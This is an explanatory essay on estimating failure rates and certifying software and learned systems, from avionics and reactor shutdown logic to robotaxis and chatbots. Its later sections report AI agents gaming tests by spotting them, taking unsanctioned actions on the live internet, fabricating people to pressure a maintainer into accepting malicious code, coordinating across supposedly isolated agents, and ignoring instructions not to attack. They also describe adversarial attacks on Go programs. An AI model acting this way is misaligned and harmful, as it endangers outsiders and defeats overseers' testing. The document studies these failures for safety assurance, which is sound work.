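Littlewood and Strigini cite a tentative analysis of FAA records in which some avionics software in service failed once every 10 million to 100 million hours, or 10 to 100 times as often as once in a billion hours. But those were systems whose failures had already prompted official safety orders, and such failures don't necessarily destroy an aircraft. The larger problem is that service records come only after the public has taken the risk, so regulators have to decide on a new type of system without them.

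Some engineers argue from the critics' own work that regulators were right not to ask for proof of a failure rate of one in a billion hours, since nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini reject this use of their argument, but they also explain that a careful process can provide evidence that a program contains no faults at all. Being 95 per cent sure that a program is perfect is a different kind of claim from saying that it fails once in a billion hours. Perfection is a reasonable aim for a few hundred lines of shutdown logic, but it is much less believable for millions of lines.

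### The same steps with a neural network

Suppose the reverser program has to judge from a camera image whether the aircraft is over a runway. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, works through a similar task, in which a network estimates how far an aircraft is from a runway's centreline and at what angle the aircraft points.

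A requirement such as "report the distance from the centreline to within a metre" is clear, but designers can't break it down into rules about pixels, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a runway in rain at dusk. They collect thousands of labelled images to use in place of detailed requirements. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) separates difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique. This difficulty comes from the task, because an engineer who refused to use a neural network would still have to say what a runway looks like. Switching to a different kind of AI would therefore leave this obstacle to certification in place.

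The next difficulty comes from deep learning itself. The code that runs a network is short and ordinary, mostly loops that multiply and add. It could pass every coverage test at Level A, because almost any image exercises all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and no individual parameter can be traced to a requirement. If the network mistakes a motorway for a runway, no reviewer can find a specific error like a misplaced bracket in ordinary code. Valentin attributes this to the lack of meaningful intermediate quantities. A conventional program would calculate something called "angle to runway", which an engineer could check using geometry.

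Researchers have proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units that the tests activate. Structural coverage is useful for ordinary code because programmers write each branch to handle a particular case, so an unexercised branch indicates that an intended behavior has not been tested. Neuron coverage lacks this justification because no programmer gives each neuron a purpose. It is also easy to satisfy. In a network of 1,000 units that are each on or off, two inputs could in principle switch every unit both ways, while the number of possible patterns is $2^{1000}$, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros.

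Rueß and Burton add that traditional safety engineering assumes deterministic behaviour, a well-defined setting, a complete specification and a human who can take over. Determinism is a lesser problem, because a network whose parameters no longer change can be made to give the same output for the same input every time. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, but that is also true of ordinary software. Losing the human fallback is more serious, because a system such as an automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any driver could step in.

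The point about perfection leads to another obstacle. Developers of conventional software try to remove every fault and fix any they find. A network that recognises runways will get some of its test images wrong, and its developers will accept that as its error rate, so nobody can argue that it is probably perfect. They can only argue that it fails rarely enough. That requires an estimate of its failure rate, which process-based certification allowed everyone to avoid.

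### What regulators are doing about it

European regulators have gone furthest towards a replacement. As Valentin describes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap in 2020 in which it expected to approve pilot-assistance AI by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. It then worked with an industry partner to study the assurance of neural networks, and in 2021 issued its first guidance, for systems that only assist a person. It extended the guidance in 2024 to systems that work in a team with people, and in November 2025 published its first proposed rules for public comment.

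The central idea is "learning assurance", in which developers trace requirements to data because they can't trace them to the network's parameters. They state the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test images cover those conditions, keep the two sets of images separate, document the training, and measure how the finished network performs. A reviewer can then check, for example, whether the images include snow-covered runways, but can't tell from this evidence what the network learned from them.

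In 2022 the FAA reported on its tests of a network for landing small aircraft with a single camera. The agency's 2024 roadmap on AI safety separates systems that have finished learning from systems that keep learning in service, and starts with the first kind. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which also concentrates on models that developers train in advance and then freeze. This is because, as the British nuclear rule about changes implies, a network that kept learning would become a new program after every update, and no one could finish checking it. Nuclear regulators are at an earlier stage. The British, American and Canadian authorities published a joint paper on AI in 2024 that offers considerations for developers but does not set out a route to approval.

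Some specialists doubt that the people writing these standards know enough about AI. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2024) complains that perhaps only one or two of the committee members he knows had worked with any AI technology beforehand. He thinks the general technical report on AI and functional safety published that January assumes a structure that AI-assisted control systems don't have.

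All this aviation work also assumes that the system has a narrow job. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it can fail in only three ways that matter: giving a false alert, giving misleading information or ceasing to predict. An engineer can assign a severity to each failure without understanding the code, and could do the same for a network that measures distance from a centreline. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model that answers questions, writes programs and operates other software. Certification of such a model would stall at this first step, before reaching the question of what its parameters mean.

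Russell therefore can't argue that aircraft software has been shown to meet a numerical limit and AI hasn't, because nobody has demonstrated one in a billion for a flight-control program before putting it into service. A narrower argument holds up better, which is that a conventional developer can show a sceptic the line of code that keeps the reversers shut in flight, while the developer of a network has no such line to show. How much that matters depends on why certification has worked so well, and Rushby says this is worth finding out before anyone changes the method or extends it to new fields. If aircraft are safe mainly because people read the code and trace it to requirements, networks lose most of the protection. If redundancy, slow design changes and honest incident reporting matter more, a narrow, frozen network could keep much of it.

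## Estimating a failure rate from tests and from use

Russell's argument gives only a small role to running a system many times and counting its failures. This method works well for some harms, but it needs many runs when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time somebody uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run, testers want to know how large $p$ could still be, so they look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

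$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A larger $p$ would make the clean run even less likely, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below $3/n$. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule works for hours of operation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give 300,000 clean hours for a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, and 300 million for one in 100 million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take three billion clean hours.

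Showing that a system meets a modest limit on its failure rate takes a manageable number of tests. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test that a utility offered its regulator for a reactor's computerised shutdown system. The system was only required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because it had a simple backup that used no software. A simulator would test it on 5,000 realistic emergencies, and handling 4,603 without a failure would be enough for 99 per cent confidence that it met this limit.

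Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what should happen if the system failed partway through the test. The engineers would find the fault, fix it and want to try again. Repeating the same test is too lenient, because a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, and a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Littlewood and Wright calculate that the repaired system should handle about 5,600 more demands without error if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, and about 6,600 if it came on the first. Both figures assume that the repair introduces no new fault. An AI developer that retrains a model after each failed safety test and then reruns the test has the same problem in a worse form, since retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the failure.

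### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing the strictest limits would require. They considered a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per ten billion hours on average. The middle column below gives their figures for how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. The last column applies the rule of three to the looser limit of one failure per billion hours.

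| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure (Butler and Finelli) | Time to collect three billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

They thought few projects could afford more than ten copies of the equipment. Running several differently written programs and taking a vote on their outputs doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently.

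Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating from the drop in a program's failure rate as bugs are fixed. They test the program until it fails, fix the bug, test again, and fit a curve to the failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first bug was fixed to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted line, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

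The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed a command and control system through 130 failures and repairs. Between the 40th and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A similar pattern is likely when people attack chatbots to find their weaknesses. A falling rate of new discoveries shows that the common weaknesses are being removed, but it is a poor guide to how many rare ones are left.

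Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. This doesn't help with a flight computer, which acts many times a second, but it does with a reactor's shutdown system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulator was realistic and the program that marked the answers was right. They also complained that other people kept attributing to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

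### What a clean record is worth

The rule of three ignores everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics takes it into account, by starting with a prior belief about the failure rate and revising it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts out almost completely ignorant, Littlewood and Strigini show that after $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

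$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, but only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000. Three billion hours without failure are enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets the aviation limit, but there is still an even chance of a failure in the next three billion. A product that runs in millions of copies may accumulate those further hours quickly.

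Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but it has to be very strong. In one simple version of their model, the engineer's prior belief counts as $b$ extra hours of running without failure. After $t_0$ hours of failure-free testing, the system has a 50% chance of running another $b + t_0$ hours without failing. To claim a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, the engineer needs a prior belief worth 999,000 hours. Almost all the assurance then comes from that belief, which needs its own evidence.

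The developer's record of earlier successes is one possible source of evidence. If a method has produced a good enough system $n$ times out of $n$, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92 per cent after ten successes out of ten. This estimate applies only if the next project resembles the previous ones, but AI companies usually want each new model to do things that the last one could not.

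Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, to neural networks. An engineer makes only a partial claim, such as being 90 per cent sure that a network fails at most once in 10,000 uses. The calculation assumes the worst about whatever the claim leaves open. If $\theta$ is the engineer's confidence that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and the required limit is a larger number $p_0$, then after $n$ clean trials the confidence that the network meets the limit is at least

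$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

At the reactor's limit of one failure in 1,000, a network needs about 2,660 failure-free trials to reach 99 per cent confidence with the 90 per cent claim, compared with 4,603 under the plain rule. If the engineer is only 50 per cent sure, it needs about 5,100, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the testing needed. At a limit of one in a billion, an engineer who is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is no higher than one in ten billion still has to run about 2.7 billion trials.

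Zhao and colleagues hope to support the initial claim with evidence from the network's development, including mathematical checks that small changes to an image don't alter the answer. They assume that the network and its conditions of use don't change and that the trials are independent, and they list justifying these assumptions as an open problem.

### A billion hours a week

The 1993 calculations assumed that test hours were scarce. But if people used a chatbot for a billion hours a week, with about six million conversations under way at any moment, it would accumulate three billion hours of use in three weeks and Butler and Finelli's ten billion in ten weeks.

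This makes many failures easy to measure. If the chatbot does something wrong once in a million hours, its developer should see about 1,000 cases a week, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6 per cent. A failure that happens once in 100 million hours should turn up ten times a week. A regulator could set limits on such failures and check that they were met without knowing what any parameter does. Assurance against harms that are frequent, visible and small therefore doesn't require understanding or proof.

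According to Ladkin and Littlewood, though, the method requires that every failure be detected. A chatbot that gives somebody the wrong dose of a medicine produces no error message, and the person may never complain. If developers notice only one failure in 100, three billion hours without a known failure are compatible with a true rate of one failure in ten million hours, a hundred times the limit.

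The three-week test also relies on public use. If the true rate is exactly one failure per billion hours, the test should produce three failures, each of which could be a disaster. A company could run six million copies privately before release, but it would have to pay for the computing, simulate six million realistic users and correctly identify failures in their conversations. It could also release the chatbot to 1 per cent of its users for a week. Ten million hours without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per three million hours, which is useful evidence about small harms but very weak evidence about a catastrophe.

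A company may replace a model by the time it has built up an impressive record. A chatbot that stays in service for three months accumulates 13 billion hours of use, but the model that replaces it starts with none. British nuclear regulators would not let the company count the old model's hours toward the new model's record.

The three billion hours are also not independent trials, because every copy has the same parameters. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, and thousands of people may try it on the day somebody posts it online. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States also had software in common. They reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a fault in that software disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

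Running more copies at once lets developers observe more users, but not over a longer period. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only during a banking panic, and panics come once every two years. Three weeks of use have about a 3 per cent chance of including one, however many people are using the chatbot. Ten thousand copies running for 34 years would collect the same number of hours but go through about 17 panics. The calculation therefore fails here even if the users are perfectly typical.

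This method cannot estimate the probability of extinction. Every record people can consult will show no extinction, because nobody would survive to consult one that did. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would take 300 million years without an extinction, and with only one world, nobody can shorten the wait by running copies. Regulators can count lesser events that might lead to extinction, such as break-ins and unauthorised copying, which is one use for red lines. To turn those counts into a probability of extinction, they would also need to know how often such events lead to something worse, and they cannot learn that from the counts alone.

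### Driverless cars

The best evidence that experience can show a learned system to be safe enough comes from robotaxis. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on their roads, or 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 225 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take ten years to cover that distance.

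Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven further than that. Its safety data cover 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the human figures come from police records, are adjusted for location and type of road, and leave out freeways.

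| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Crashes avoided | Waymo crashes implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 3 |

The last column follows from the other two. If the 841 avoided crashes are 82 per cent of the expected total, that total was about 1,026, which leaves 185. This difference is too large to be luck. Waymo raises the human figures because people don't report every minor injury to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this correction at 32 per cent, but without it Waymo's cars would still have had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes.

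The 95 per cent figure is based on about three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still very good. Deaths are even rarer, and Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse them separately. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes one death in the federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car. Waymo was apparently not to blame, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Even if that were the only death in all 271 million miles, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national average for human drivers. Any earlier death would raise that limit. The mileage alone therefore doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in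 fewer deaths, though the reduction in serious injuries makes it likely.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that the injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, but that in Austin the overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

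The results apply only to the places where the cars drove, which Waymo says have almost no snow. Waymo also says the comparison can't fully allow for the time of day. Freeways are another gap, and this matters in practice because Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Critics quoted by Infobae add that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. That objection matters if the question is whether Waymo's software drives better than an alert person in a new car, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with average drivers.

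Waymo's record also spans several years of software changes, so it is partly evidence about how the company develops and checks its cars. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers can build trust by making small improvements and leaving each in service long enough to measure it. Waymo added about 50 million miles from April through June. At its past rate, that distance should produce about 34 injury crashes, so an update that doubled the rate would soon be obvious. It should produce less than one serious-injury crash, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

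If the cars average 20 miles an hour, which is a guess, three serious crashes in 271 million miles come to about one per 4.5 million hours, more than 200 times the limit of one per billion hours. Experience has given strong assurance that a learned system can keep failures to around one per million hours, in a job where a single failure harms a few people and the company can correct the fault before the next failure.

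### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

With a language model, unlike a pump or a valve, testers can calculate the chance of a particular failure without waiting for it to happen. They multiply the model's probabilities for each successive word in a forbidden reply to get the probability of the whole reply. Two statistical techniques use these probabilities to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures.

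Importance sampling tests a system more often on inputs that are likely to cause failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million leads to a forbidden reply. A million ordinary test prompts would have only a 1 per cent chance of including one. If testers build a special set in which such prompts are 10,000 times more common, a million prompts from it should include about 100. Dividing the failure rate in this set by 10,000 then gives the true rate, one in 100 million. But the testers need to know how much more common they have made these prompts, and the set has to include every kind of prompt that causes the failure. If they overlook one kind, the estimate will be too low, and they won't be able to tell from the result.

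The other technique extrapolates from the worst prompts found so far. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a billion chance of producing a forbidden reply, the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100 million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in ten million chance. Each tenfold increase in prompts makes the worst one ten times more likely to produce the reply. If this continued, ten billion prompts would include one that produced it a tenth of the time. Testers could predict this after 10,000 prompts, without having seen a failure.

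The prediction depends heavily on the slope. The worst of ten billion prompts produces the reply about 3 per cent of the time if the danger grows eightfold at each step, and about 30 per cent if it grows twelvefold. Butler and Finelli's debugging curves had the same weakness, but testers learn more from each test here because it gives a number instead of a pass or a fail.

Neither technique works well for a failure that has a sharp trigger. If a model behaves perfectly until a prompt contains a particular password, 10,000 ordinary prompts may show no upward trend to extend. Testers also have to recognise the failure, which is easy for a forbidden word and hard for a plan that a model carries out over several hours through thousands of harmless-looking steps. And they can check an estimate only against failures common enough to count in some other way. If a method predicts one-in-a-million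 failures accurately, there is some reason to trust it at one in ten million, but nobody could check it at one in ten billion, the share of Russell's limit left for each system when ten companies each release ten a year.

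## When the conditions of use cannot be listed in advance

A failure rate describes how a system performs in particular conditions. Waymo's record, for example, comes from cities with almost no snow. Any estimate based on counting failures, including the three-divided-by-$n$ rule, assumes that the system will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in the test. To make that assumption reasonable, engineers state an operating domain, the range of conditions that the system is designed for and that its assurance covers.

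### Stating a domain

A landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image has a fairly simple domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines one with three conditions: the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible in the image, and it is clear daylight with no bad weather. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of runway images for training and testing such systems, gives the cone's dimensions. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the start of the runway and no more than 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, which is about 314 metres at the far end and 15 metres at the near end. The nose can point between 15 degrees down and 5 degrees up. The limits on roll and yaw change with distance, and EASA asks developers to record when the acceptable range of one quantity depends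 on another.

Instruments other than the camera can check most of these conditions. Navigation equipment gives the position, a clock gives the time of day, and the airport reports fog. Checking that nothing blocks the view of the runway is harder because it requires interpreting the image, which is the task the network was built to do. Developers also have to decide which conditions belong on the list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes the lack of further guidance on this decision and proposes a standard table for it.

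Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) write in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that domains for self-driving cars start from scenarios instead. A scenario might be a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van in the rain. Scenarios are presumably used because a car's difficulties depend so much on what other people do, which a table of angles and distances can't capture. A car company can still shrink its domain when it finds a problem, as Waymo did when it paused its freeway service.

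A general-purpose language model has no operating domain in this sense, because it accepts any text. The developer's terms of use may forbid certain requests, but the model receives them anyway. Like a runway camera, it has more possible inputs than anyone could count. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{500}$ possible requests of 100 fragments each. For the camera, a handful of quantities, such as distance, angle and light, capture most of what makes one runway image harder than another, so testers can spread their tests across the range of each. Testing a chatbot is harder because nobody has a comparable list for the things people type into it.

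Tools make it even harder to list the conditions of use in advance. A landing aid has no influence over the weather, but a model that can run programs, browse the web and send messages partly determines its own next input. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly and overlook the people and institutions around it. The ability to use language widens that boundary, because it involves the system in far more of its users' affairs than its designers may have expected.

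### How a rare input can dominate

Suppose engineers can sort inputs into kinds. If kind $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of all inputs, and the system fails on it with probability $p_i$, the overall probability of failure is

$$P = \sum_i f_i \, p_i.$$

The table applies this to an imaginary landing aid.

| Kind of approach | Share of approaches | Chance of failure | Failures per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
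| Clear day | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.9 |
| Haze or dusk | 9.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Low sun on a wet runway | 0.01% | 1 in 10 | 10.0 |
| All | 100% | about 1 in 84,000 | 11.9 |

The last kind makes up one in 10,000 approaches but accounts for 84 per cent of the failures. A random test of 1,000 approaches has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. If the testers left that kind out, they would estimate 1.9 failures per million, about a sixth of the true rate.

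Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in use. Its most ordinary form is drift, in which the world changes but the system doesn't. If the landing aid moves to a rainier coast, and low sun on a wet runway becomes ten times as common, the same formula shows the failure rate rising to about 102 per million, even though the network is unchanged. European aviation guidance covers only networks that developers freeze before approval, which keeps the $p_i$ constant but doesn't stop the $f_i$ from changing.

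Engineers can manage drift if they have a good list of the conditions of use. They count how often each condition occurs in service, put the new frequencies into the formula and get a new failure rate without retesting anything. But the count will miss any condition that isn't on the list. For a chatbot, that could be a new drug, a new fraud or a newly discovered use.

### Opponents who search for failures

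Drift does not depend on where a system is weak, but an attacker looks for the kind of input with the highest $p_i$ and supplies only that. For the imaginary landing aid, that would raise the failure rate to one in ten, 8,400 times the normal figure. Nobody can arrange the low sun this would require, but a chatbot is open to this kind of attack because anyone can choose what to type into it.

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, in the research that Russell described to the Senate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker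 was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

The ring attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it wasn't winning through greater skill at Go. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never played.

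The rules of Go define every legal move, so a Go program's operating domain can be stated exactly. The program KataGo still failed inside that domain, on positions that almost never came up when it trained by playing against itself. A precise domain therefore isn't enough for assurance if an opponent can choose which parts of it the system faces.

The obvious response is to train the program on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

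- KataGo's developer had added hand-written examples of ring positions to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. After the researchers trained that attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computing spent on the defence, it won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on the old trick.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games against it.
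- They replaced KataGo's network with a different type, in case the old type was to blame, and ring attacks beat that one too.

The defences helped somewhat. Attackers needed more computing against a defender that searched further ahead, and at 65,536 positions per move the last attacker from the nine rounds won only 42 per cent of games. The researchers could also query the defender's network as often as they liked, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can limit and monitor queries. Still, Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been an easy case: the program is far better than any human, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and beginners can learn to avoid the trap. Chatbots have none of these advantages. When a developer reports that a model now resists every known attack, the Go results suggest that this is almost no evidence that it will resist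 a new one.

### Systems that can tell a test from real use

A test can also mislead when the system responds to signs that it is being tested, because tasks that look like tests are common in the laboratory and rare outside it. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks that look like tests and once in 100 that look real. If 95 per cent of the laboratory's tasks look like tests, testers will measure about 6 failures per 10,000. If 5 per cent of tasks in service look like tests, the rate there will be about 95 per 10,000, roughly sixteen times as high. Running more tests of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of the laboratory rate, but not of the rate in service.

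Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 transcripts of AI systems taking tests and 333 of real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among models anyone can download, larger ones tended to be better at telling tests from real use.

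A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or behave differently when it does. Many of the tests in the collection were also short question-and-answer exercises, which are probably easier to spot than realistic tasks. Other measurements are based on what models write in their reasoning during a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs that showed scheming. They also report that the rate of such remarks in a later Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognised a test, since a model can do so without writing anything about it.

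There is evidence that the difference affects behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that it would score well by obeying them. Its researchers sometimes found the written reasoning so convoluted that they couldn't tell whether the model was treating a task as a test. A tester who knows that the measured rate is biased, but not in which direction, can't simply add a safety margin.

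### Agents on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

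| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the challenge, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

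The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate is roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, but this is only a rough guide because it assumes the runs were independent, and some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The 8 per cent rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary use. It does show that even professional testers can be surprised by behaviour they weren't testing for.

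A larger incident had happened earlier that month, when OpenAI agents in another hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent research organisation, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, adds that the agent behind the breach also got into four other public services. Because the 700 agents acted together, they cannot be counted as 700 separate trials.

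To find out how general its own problem was, AISI then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, nearly three times its share of bad runs in the live test, where the count covered a wider range of actions. Each simulation began with a record of failed attempts, which may have made drastic methods more likely. Anthropic's later models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs or fewer.

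Järviniemi and colleagues can't confirm that this apparent rapid progress is real. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in the later models' runs. The later models' better scores could reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. The simulation may have made Astra's score worse than it would be in real use.

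In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed the original incident in simulation and added more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack failed to stop it in 3 of 25 runs. A question about what a model should do is a different kind of input from a long, difficult task, so a test made of questions would have scored Mythos 5 much higher than its conduct justified.

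### Restricting, watching and widening use

Developers can reply that nobody releases a system into every situation at once. They can restrict what it is allowed to do, watch it closely, and widen its use as evidence accumulates.

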